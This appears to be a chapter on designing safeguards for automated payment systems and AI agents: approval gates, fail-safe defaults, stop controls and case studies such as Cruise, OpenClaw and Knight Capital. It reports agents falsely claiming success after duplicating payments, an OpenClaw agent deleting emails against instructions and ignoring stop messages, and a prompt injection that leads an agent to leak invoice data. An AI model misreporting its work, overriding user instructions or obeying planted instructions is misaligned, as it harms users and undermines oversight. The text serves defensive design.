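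The protection depends on the receiving service. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a service may discard an identifier after a set period, making later retries unsafe. Many tools don't accept identifiers, and MCP's standard hints can mark a call as harmless to repeat but can't specify how to attach an identifier. A developer therefore has to check whether each tool accepts identifiers and how long it keeps them.

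The identifier should also be tied to the debt, not just to one message. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), simulated sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents did so in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each received nine such requests; Opus refused all of them and Sonnet paid all of them. An identifier for each purchase would have shown that the agent had already paid, but an identifier for each request would not have, because these were new requests.

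When the office reconciles its log with the bank's, it should also check that each invoice has exactly one payment. It should use the bank's authoritative record, since *FinalityBench* (2026) found that agents relying on copies made mistakes because the copies were out of date. In Li's tests, strong models duplicated more actions with a lagging record than with no way of checking at all, because without one they usually asked a person.

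Reconciliation has to count payments as well as confirm that everyone received one. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent had to send $200 to each of eight colleagues. The first payment returned an error after it had gone through, and in one run the agent paid that colleague twice. The task's automatic check still passed because all eight people had received payments of $200. The agent's own report can't replace the count either, since Li found that agents reported success in 90% of the tasks in which they had duplicated something.

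### Refuse, simplify, hand over or shut down

A failed component or an input that makes no sense may also make it unclear whether a system should act. Designers have four main options and should choose among them in advance for each kind of failure.

Refusing a single action suits cases where waiting does little harm, such as a payment that isn't due until Friday. If the work has to continue, the system can switch to a simpler rule, which must not need the component that failed. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, gives the example of a driverless train that loses its laser sensor. The train can continue using cameras, at a lower speed and with more distance from obstacles. The lower speed makes the weaker sensors good enough.

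Handing over to a person works only if that person is available, understands the situation and has time to act. A clerk may have several hours to resolve a doubtful invoice, while someone in a moving car may have two seconds. Shutting down is the simplest option to build and test, but it is safe only if the stopped system does no harm.

### Failing closed and failing open

A check fails closed if the action stops when the check is unavailable, and fails open if the action goes ahead. The invoice office's payee-name check fails open, because the payment service treats a blank result as approval.

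The choice depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the chance that the unchecked action is wrong, *L* the loss that would remain after recovery and *c* the cost of holding the action back, it is better to hold when:

**p × L > c**

A check on deleting a customer's only copy of a database should fail closed, because *L* is enormous and an hour's delay does almost no harm. A spelling check on an internal memo can fail open.

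Failing open and failing closed can both kill people. If a gas heater's flame sensor fails and the valve stays open, the room may fill with gas. If an electronic door lock stays locked when the power fails, it may trap people in a fire. A hospital drug cabinet that stays locked while its network is down prevents theft, but it also stops nurses from getting adrenaline for a patient who has stopped breathing. Hospitals can reduce that danger with an emergency key that leaves a record, so that a nurse can open the cabinet and explain afterwards.

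An attacker has a reason to crash a check that fails open, and can use one that fails closed to stop the service. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train that doesn't leave the station because its software misidentifies a sticker on the platform as an obstacle.

### Systems that cannot safely stop

An aircraft in flight can reach a safe state only by landing, so its fallback must be a working controller, like the simpler one that backs up the Boeing 777's main controller. It also needs enough fuel, power and working equipment to finish the landing. A drone that waits until its battery is nearly empty before heading home can no longer reach its safe state, even though every part still works.

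The right default for an infusion pump depends on the drug. Too much of an opioid can stop a patient's breathing, so if the pump detects that the dose may be wrong, it should usually stop and sound an alarm. Noradrenaline, which supports blood pressure in very ill patients, wears off within minutes, and stopping it suddenly can be fatal, so the pump should generally continue at the last rate a clinician confirmed while it alerts staff. The hardware may be identical in both cases, so the pump needs the drug's identity to select a fallback.

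Automated insulin pumps commonly return to a preset background rate when glucose readings stop arriving. This avoids both a sudden overdose and a complete lack of insulin, but the fixed rate can't respond to a meal. It is only safe for a while, because the patient's condition changes. This kind of fallback therefore needs a time limit and someone who will act when it runs out.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

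On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right, but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) beneath it.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car's software chose between pulling over and staying still based on who or what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over. Pulling over can be sensible after a scrape with another car, since a vehicle standing in traffic may cause a second crash, but it was the worse choice here because a person was under the car.

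In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The analysis includes Cruise's scale of fallbacks for equipment failures:

| State | What still works | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Everything, with a minor fault | Finishes its shift |
| DS2 | Normal driving, with a fault in a safety system | Completes its trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
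| DS3 | Driving at risk | Pulls over and parks |
| DS4 | Only the backup driving system | Slows gradually and stops away from junctions |
| DS5 | No primary driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The car was in none of these states just before the accident. Its equipment was working, so a fallback triggered by faulty equipment could not have helped. The car selected its response based on an incorrect assessment of what had happened.

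A more cautious default would be to stay still after any collision with a person, or with something the car can't identify, until someone confirms that the space around and under the car is clear. The car can still move a minute later, but moving too soon could drag someone and cause injuries that can't be undone. Staying still can also lead to a second collision or block an ambulance, and this default would be wrong on a railway crossing.

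Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driving systems and said the updated version would have kept the car still. The company had taken about three weeks to search its driving data and run simulations, partly because the circumstances were so rare. That is a reason to set a safe default for unclear collisions instead of trying to list every kind in advance.

Cruise's handling of the aftermath also did the company serious harm. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to rely on a full video to inform the officials, but connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing all of it, and nobody described the dragging to them aloud. The investigators did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the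 company paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

California also passed a law in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, that requires companies operating driverless cars to run an emergency phone line and fit each car with a two-way voice link. A firefighter at the scene can then tell a remote operator that someone is under the car. The law makes the company easier to reach, but the car's designers still decide whether it stops where it is or pulls over.

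### A hold, a cap and a default for the invoice office

To set these controls, the office needs to know what a late payment costs. European law lets a business supplier charge interest plus at least €40 when a payment is late. At 10% a year, one day's interest on €4,800 is €1.32, so paying the stationery supplier a day late could cost €41.32. If a wrong payment can't be recovered, holding this one for a day is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 0.9% (41.32 ÷ 4,800).

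As soon as the model proposes an account, the payment service compares it with the supplier record and holds the payment if they differ. On a normal day, this holds about 20 correct payments. The faulty update would add about ten wrong ones, so roughly a third of the held payments would be wrong, far above the 0.9%. At five minutes each, a clerk could resolve all 30 in two and a half hours, in time for that day's file. Any payment the clerk can't resolve stays out of the file, and the clerk's manager gets a list of any held for more than a day.

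The office asks its bank to refuse payments beyond a total of €4 million a day. If the day's payments average €1,500, the file comes to €3 million, so this cap would block a second copy of the file, even one sent from the contractor's machine. The payment service also stops the whole file if 200 accounts fail the comparison, because a fault that large may have scrambled the amounts too, which the comparison doesn't check. Stopping the file would cost about €81,000 if every payment were due that day and every supplier charged for the delay. Even then, stopping is worthwhile if the chance of losing the full €3 million is above 2.7%.

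If the payee-name check is down, the office relies on the supplier record. If the record is down too, holding the entire file could cost more than sending it, since even the faulty update would misdirect only about €15,000 (10 × €1,500). By default, the office therefore holds payments that aren't due yet, which costs almost nothing, and due payments above €8,500. It sends smaller due payments because, at an error rate of 0.5%, the expected loss is less than the late charge. If the bank sends no receipt, the payment service resends the same file with the same identifiers, provided the office has confirmed that its bank ignores repeats.

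When the supplier record is working, the comparison holds the €4,800 payment at 09:10, and a clerk can correct the account before lunch. If the record is down on the day the invoice is due, the money goes to the delivery company. Lowering the limit to €4,000 would prevent that, but the office would then pay more in late charges, on average, than it saved.

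## Human approval before an action

When the payment service holds the €4,800 payment, a clerk has to decide whether to release it. The comparison with the supplier record catches nearly all of the faulty update's ten wrong payments a day, but that helps only if the clerk recognises them as wrong. A clerk who released a fifth of them would still send about two a day to the wrong accounts. How much approval helps therefore depends on how often people refuse harmful actions, which varies widely with what they see and how many requests they get.

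### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers, so the mode's classifier now makes decisions that users used to make one by one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the evidence behind the change.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

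The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The two sets of decisions overlapped as follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the classifier or a person could block a command, adding the person would have cut the misses only from 116 to 110. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

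The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% of the commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. They may often do so because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted a danger, but the higher rejection rate does suggest that people read plans more closely than commands.

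By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, all from May and June 2026 and flagged by its safety monitoring. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. Actions graded as seriously harmful, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, and not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

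### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic measured auto mode's miss rate itself. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than the company had reported at the time, largely because the classifier did not check file edits.

The testers' own code was not at risk. An engineer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully, or might be in more of a hurry. The comparison also counts only misses, so a check that blocked every command would get a perfect score. The company had previously put the classifier's false alarm rate at 0.4%, but it gives no figure for the testers, who may also have refused harmless commands.

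The flagged sessions are weaker evidence because they come only from users who agreed to share their data. Those users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the monitoring flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead of manual.

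Even so, the case against the routine permission prompt is strong. If engineers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve 59% of them. The case for relying on the classifier alone is weaker when an action can't be undone because, as the developer Simon Willison points out, the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is consistent with the study, because reviewing one planned database change is very different from answering a fiftieth prompt.

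### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation and discount information that contradicts it. It can also lead people to miss a problem because the system raised no alert. A clerk may trust a payment more just because the gate let it through.

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, because its reviewers are highly trained and researchers can often establish the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3%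 to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Training people to question AI does not reliably prevent this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. The half who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received advice without errors. The physicians could ignore the AI, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

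Pathologists have shown smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists dropped a correct first judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists were misled into adopting its error in 12 of those 120. Part of the gap with the radiologists comes from the denominator, since the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right.

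AI advice can also help people more than it misleads them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions unaided, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

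The AI's sources strongly affected which answers physicians abandoned. When the AI was wrong and a physician had initially been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The samples are small, but they suggest a risk in approval screens where all the evidence comes from the system under review.

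Silent failures are especially hard for a reviewer to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that made a check fail visibly, but often felt confident while missing those that passed the available checks. Many had run only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect. Similarly, a clerk who confirms only that every field is complete would approve the delivery company's account.

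### The case for a human decision

Some decisions depend on circumstances that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) sets out this argument for human oversight before criticising the policies that rest on it. Judges and social workers apply general policies to individuals whose situations may be unusual, and an algorithm that follows fixed rules cannot adapt to a case outside them. Similarly, a clerk in an accounts office may remember that a supplier phoned yesterday to warn of forged invoices, but the payment software has no field for recording that call.

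The argument is stronger for agents, whose behaviour is harder to test in advance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. They argue that people need to assess these actions while the agent is running, because some are irreversible and reviewing the finished output would be too late.

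Accountability is another reason to require human approval. A person can explain a decision, answer questions about it and lose a job or a licence over it. Many people would say that someone facing a prison sentence or the use of force is owed a human decision, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

### The case against nominal oversight

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such systems. Most of that research suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people the algorithm would have released, and they tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score.

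Requiring human oversight that doesn't work can do harm, because the requirement makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also lets an agency claim credit for the algorithm's accuracy and blame an employee for the algorithm's errors. After facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

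*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators shut off the backup pumps because they thought there was too much water. The control room readings were misleading, and managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters for weeks, but early news coverage focused on human error.

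In experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants shifted responsibility for a shared error from the AI to the human member of a team, even when they were that human. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar case in a hospital, where a nurse takes the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous recommendation.

Poor design can make an approver almost certain to fail. In Military Times, the engineer Mikey Dickerson recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s that often stopped with an obscure error message. Operators had to press P to proceed, and they became so used to it that they also pressed it during real malfunctions. Six patients received overdoses, and three died. Dickerson considers it a design failure to give a person no function except approving a machine's actions.

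These critics all still want people involved. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before starting. Green also argues that even perfect oversight of individual decisions would not justify a system that violates people's rights. Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, similarly wants people to use their judgement earlier, when they choose a system's data, aims and limits.

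### Evidence that could settle part of the dispute

The two sides disagree partly about an empirical question, whether adding an approver prevents more harm than it causes. Testing this would require comparing the system alone, the person alone and the two together on the same actions. The trial would have to run for months, keep harmful actions as rare as they are in real work, and count both the harmful actions people approved and the good ones they refused.

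Existing trials give the critics some support. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites randomised trials in which physicians working with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. Figures from Chanda and colleagues also imply that the AI's answer was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who had seen it, so accepting every AI answer would have produced a better score.

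But a written test question contains everything needed to answer it, so it can't test the main advantage that defenders claim for human approvers, which is knowing things the system doesn't. A fair trial would include cases where the decisive fact is missing from the system's data, like the supplier's phone call. If approvers did no better than the system on those cases either, the practical argument for having them would be weak.

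The claim about blame also needs evidence from real incidents. Investigators could record whether each approver had the information, time and power to refuse, and whom the organisation then held responsible. If organisations regularly punish approvers who had none of these, Elish's criticism applies to those organisations. No trial could settle all of the disagreement, because a right to a human decision does not depend on error rates. Nobody has such a right in the invoice office, where the approval step is worth the clerk's time only if it stops wrong payments or releases good ones.

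### Fewer requests

According to *When Agents Act Unwatched*, a person is a real control only if they have the right evidence, an independent basis for judgement and the power to stop the action before it takes effect. A clerk who has one hour to review 2,000 payments has less than two seconds for each, which is too little time to consider the evidence seriously.

The usual remedy is to sort the actions first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a low-risk list and sends only the rest to a person. An organisation can draw up both lists from its grades of reversibility and severity.

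Sending people fewer requests doesn't necessarily make them more careful, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

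| How people gave permission | Average requests | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Approved what a model referred to them | 10 | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred ten actions for approval, including all seven that overreached, so reviewers should have refused seven of the ten requests. Yet they were no stricter than people who reviewed every action. The requests were worded the same way in every group. This is a reason to tell reviewers why the gate flagged an action, but Yan did not test doing so.

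People who set their own rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. It isn't clear why they were more lenient than other participants, and some of them joined later without random assignment. An "ask me" rule only postpones a decision, so if an organisation already knows that an agent should never delete backups, it should forbid that outright.

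### What the screen should show

A request for approval can look harmless when the danger lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

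They tested four screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
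| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence, in this case that the attachment came from the full invoice data, may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, so people who rarely see a harmful one would probably do worse.

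Real approval prompts often resemble the first two screens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

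The facts on the approval screen should come from somewhere other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues used a separate recorder that logs the agent's actions and does not rely on the agent's own account of them. They also recommend checking again if the details of the action change after approval. A separate recorder can still miss things, and a confidently worded but wrong summary might mislead reviewers as badly as the agent would, though the researchers have not yet tested this.

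Having the reviewer make a judgement before seeing the system's answer may also help. Green cites studies in which this improved people's decisions. The clerk could look up the supplier's account before seeing the one the model proposed. Independent warnings can help as well. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received AI advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. Those who also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on three other models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

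### Time, refusal and a second person

Reviewers need enough time to use the evidence. In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent an average of eight seconds on each. That may be long enough to refuse a lounge pass, but not to compare an invoice with a supplier's record. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and having them keep practising the underlying work, because people who only approve gradually lose the skill to spot errors.

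A reviewer must also be free to reject an action. If a clerk can approve a payment with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the software encourages approval. So does a manager who counts late payments but not wrong ones. Rejecting should be as easy as approving, and the reviewer should also have the option to ask for more information.

For the most serious actions, such as deleting a company's last backup, a second person should also have to agree. That person should examine the evidence, ideally from a different source, without knowing what the first person decided. Otherwise both may trust the same misleading screen, and each may assume the other has checked properly.

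### Forty-nine requests in the invoice office

Suppose the office's supplier record is too incomplete for the usual comparison, so it uses a weaker gate that flags 90% of wrong payments and 2% of correct ones. The faulty update has made 10 of the day's 2,000 payments wrong:

- The gate flags 10 × 0.90 = 9 wrong payments and lets one through.
- It also flags 1,990 × 0.02 = 39.8 correct payments.
- The reviewer therefore gets about 49 requests.
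- If the reviewer stops 80% of the wrong payments, 9 × 0.20 = 1.8 of them still go out.

In total, 2.8 wrong payments go out, including the one that the gate missed. At five minutes each, reviewing the 49 requests takes about four hours, compared with 167 hours for all 2,000 payments.

The result depends heavily on the reviewer. The table borrows the catch rates of Anthropic's testers to show what happens if the clerk is no more attentive than they were:

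| Arrangement | Requests to people | Wrong payments sent |
|---|---|---|
| No gate and no reviewer | 0 | 10 |
| No gate, and a reviewer who stops 5% | 2,000 | 9.5 |
| Gate, and a reviewer who stops 13.6% | 49 | 8.8 |
| Gate, and a reviewer who stops 80% | 49 | 2.8 |
| Gate, and two such reviewers who must both approve | 98 | 2.0 |
| Gate that blocks whatever it flags | 0 | 1, with about 40 correct payments blocked |

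The row with two reviewers assumes that half of each reviewer's misses have a common cause. At least one wrong payment goes out however many reviewers the office adds, because nobody reviews the payment that the gate missed.

The last row has the fewest wrong payments, so the reviewer mainly releases the 40 correct ones. A cautious reviewer will also delay a few of those. If the reviewer refused 14% of them, as volunteers who saw the best screen did in the study by Hossain and colleagues, about six suppliers would be paid late, at a cost of roughly €240, while stopping 7.2 wrong payments averaging €1,500 each would save €10,800.

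An 80% catch rate will be hard to sustain. On a normal day, all 40 or so flagged payments are correct. If the faulty update arrives after a year, the clerk will have released about 10,000 flagged payments without finding anything wrong. The office could add a few fake payments with errors to the queue each week, have the software remove them before it signs the file, and tell the clerk afterwards which ones they were. The clerk would then have some payments to refuse each week, and the office could see whether the catch rate was falling.

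For the €4,800 invoice, the screen should show that the money would go to an account the office has never used for the stationery supplier. The scanned invoice and the bank's record of the last payment to that supplier should appear beside this warning, with the account number highlighted in each. The clerk can then phone the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

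## Stopping a system and taking over from it

The clerk who phones the supplier has hours to get an answer, because the €4,800 payment stays out of the file until someone releases it. A colleague who notices at 15:48 that the signed file is full of wrong accounts has 12 minutes before the system reaches its commit point. By then a stop is the only control left, and it works only if people can use it in time.

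### The time budget

Stopping an action takes four steps, and together they have to fit into the time that is left:

**time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time before the commit point**

The table applies this to a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, and to the invoice file after it is signed at 15:45 and before it reaches the bank. The response times in the table are invented.

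| | Deleting a disk | Invoice file, if the manager must agree | Invoice file, if the clerk may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Understand | 5 seconds | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Decide | 2 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Act | 3 seconds | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 12 seconds | 19 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time available | 9 seconds | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

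In the first column, somebody is already watching the screen and reacts quickly, but the stop still comes too late to save the disk. It protects only what the agent would have deleted next. A better button would not change this, because saving the disk requires a gate before the deletion or a delay after it.

An agent that throws away two emails a second will get through 360 in the three minutes it takes someone to react.

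Most of the delay for the invoice file comes from finding the manager. Letting the clerk decide saves nine minutes and requires no new software, but the office would have to accept a few unnecessary stops.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and connects to services such as email. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running it on a Mac mini at home and instructing it through a chat app on her phone. She asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison reproduces, she said this had been working well on a small test inbox.

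Her real inbox was much larger. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent nears that limit, its software replaces the older text with a summary. This step, called compaction, loses detail, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains. According to Yue, it lost her instruction to wait, and the agent began clearing the inbox.

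At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini and stopped the agent by ending all its processes there.

Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the exchange that followed, in which the agent wrote that it remembered Yue's instruction, had violated it, and had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply doesn't show that the agent still had it while deleting the emails. Email services usually keep trashed messages for some weeks, so she may have recovered most of them.

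The agent also wrote a rule to get approval in future and saved it in a file that survives compaction. This makes the rule harder to lose, but it is still only an instruction to the model. A read-only credential for the inbox would have prevented the deletions regardless of what remained in the model's context.

### Why the stop messages failed

OpenClaw's software compared each incoming message with a short list of stop words and ended the run if the message matched one, without involving the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the code, shows that the list had six entries: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The message had to consist of one of those words alone, or of the command "/stop". If Yue's version used this list, none of her three messages matched, though "stop" by itself would have.

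The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" as stop commands. A test in the same change still required the software to ignore "do not do that", but the notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) also include that phrase, so all three of Yue's messages would now end a run.

Strict matching keeps the agent from ending a task when a user writes "stop by the shop on the way", but a person in a panic will not remember a list of approved phrases. When the agent is sorting email, it would be safer to pause on anything that resembles a stop command and then ask, because an unnecessary stop wastes only a few seconds, while a missed one can result in the loss of an inbox.

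According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, any other message sent during a run normally goes to the model at its next break, as guidance that it may or may not follow. Conversation is therefore a flawed stop control, because the component that has gone wrong has to understand the request and comply. A stop must not depend on the component it is meant to stop. The same guide breaks this rule by telling users to ask the agent to end programs it has left running in the background.

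| How someone stops the agent | What the stop depends on | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A request in the chat | The model complying | Everything, if it doesn't |
| A stop word that the harness recognises | The right words and a working harness | Background programs and some sub-agents |
| Ending the processes on the computer | Access to that computer | Requests already sent, and copies running elsewhere |
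| Cancelling the credential at the receiving service | The service enforcing the change at once | Actions the service has already accepted |

The method in each row relies less on the agent than the one above it. Only the last also stops a copy of the agent that nobody knew about.

### Queued jobs, sub-agents and live credentials

An agent can hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which work in parallel and may keep running after the first agent is stopped. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, which describes a later version than Yue's, typing "/stop" in the chat that started the work also ends the sub-agents and clears the queue of waiting messages. Another OpenClaw stop command, in its ordinary form, doesn't reach the sub-agents. Anthropic's Claude Code also uses separate controls. One key combination cancels the current output, and another, which users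 must press twice within three seconds, ends background sub-agents.

Someone in a hurry will probably use the first control they find, so the most obvious stop control should have the widest scope. It should also report what it failed to stop. OpenClaw's "/stop", for example, reports how many sub-agents it ended and how many it could not end.

Restarting a system can undo a stop. If someone kills OpenClaw's main program and starts it again, recently interrupted sub-agents resume without a new prompt. This is convenient after a power cut but dangerous after an emergency stop, and the software may have no way to distinguish the two. An emergency stop should therefore set a flag that survives a restart and keeps old work from resuming until a person clears it.

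The invoice office has the same problem. Its payment service resends the file whenever the bank fails to send a receipt. If a clerk stops the file at 15:55 by unplugging the network cable, the service will try to resend it as soon as someone plugs the cable back in.

Credentials also remain valid after the process that used them ends. The signing key still works after the payment service is shut down, and the contractor's test copy still holds it. The office can stop both by asking the bank to suspend the key. Some services keep accepting an access token until it expires, even after its owner has cancelled it, so an organisation needs to find out in advance how quickly a cancellation takes effect.

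### Knight Capital and the wrong repair

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million through a fault in ordinary automation that involved no AI. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

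Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a disused program called Power Peg. The new orders carried a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so the eighth server ran it. Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted shares and had not retested the rest. The server therefore kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

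Knight had time to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", and the market did not open until 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but nothing linked the limit to the flow of orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

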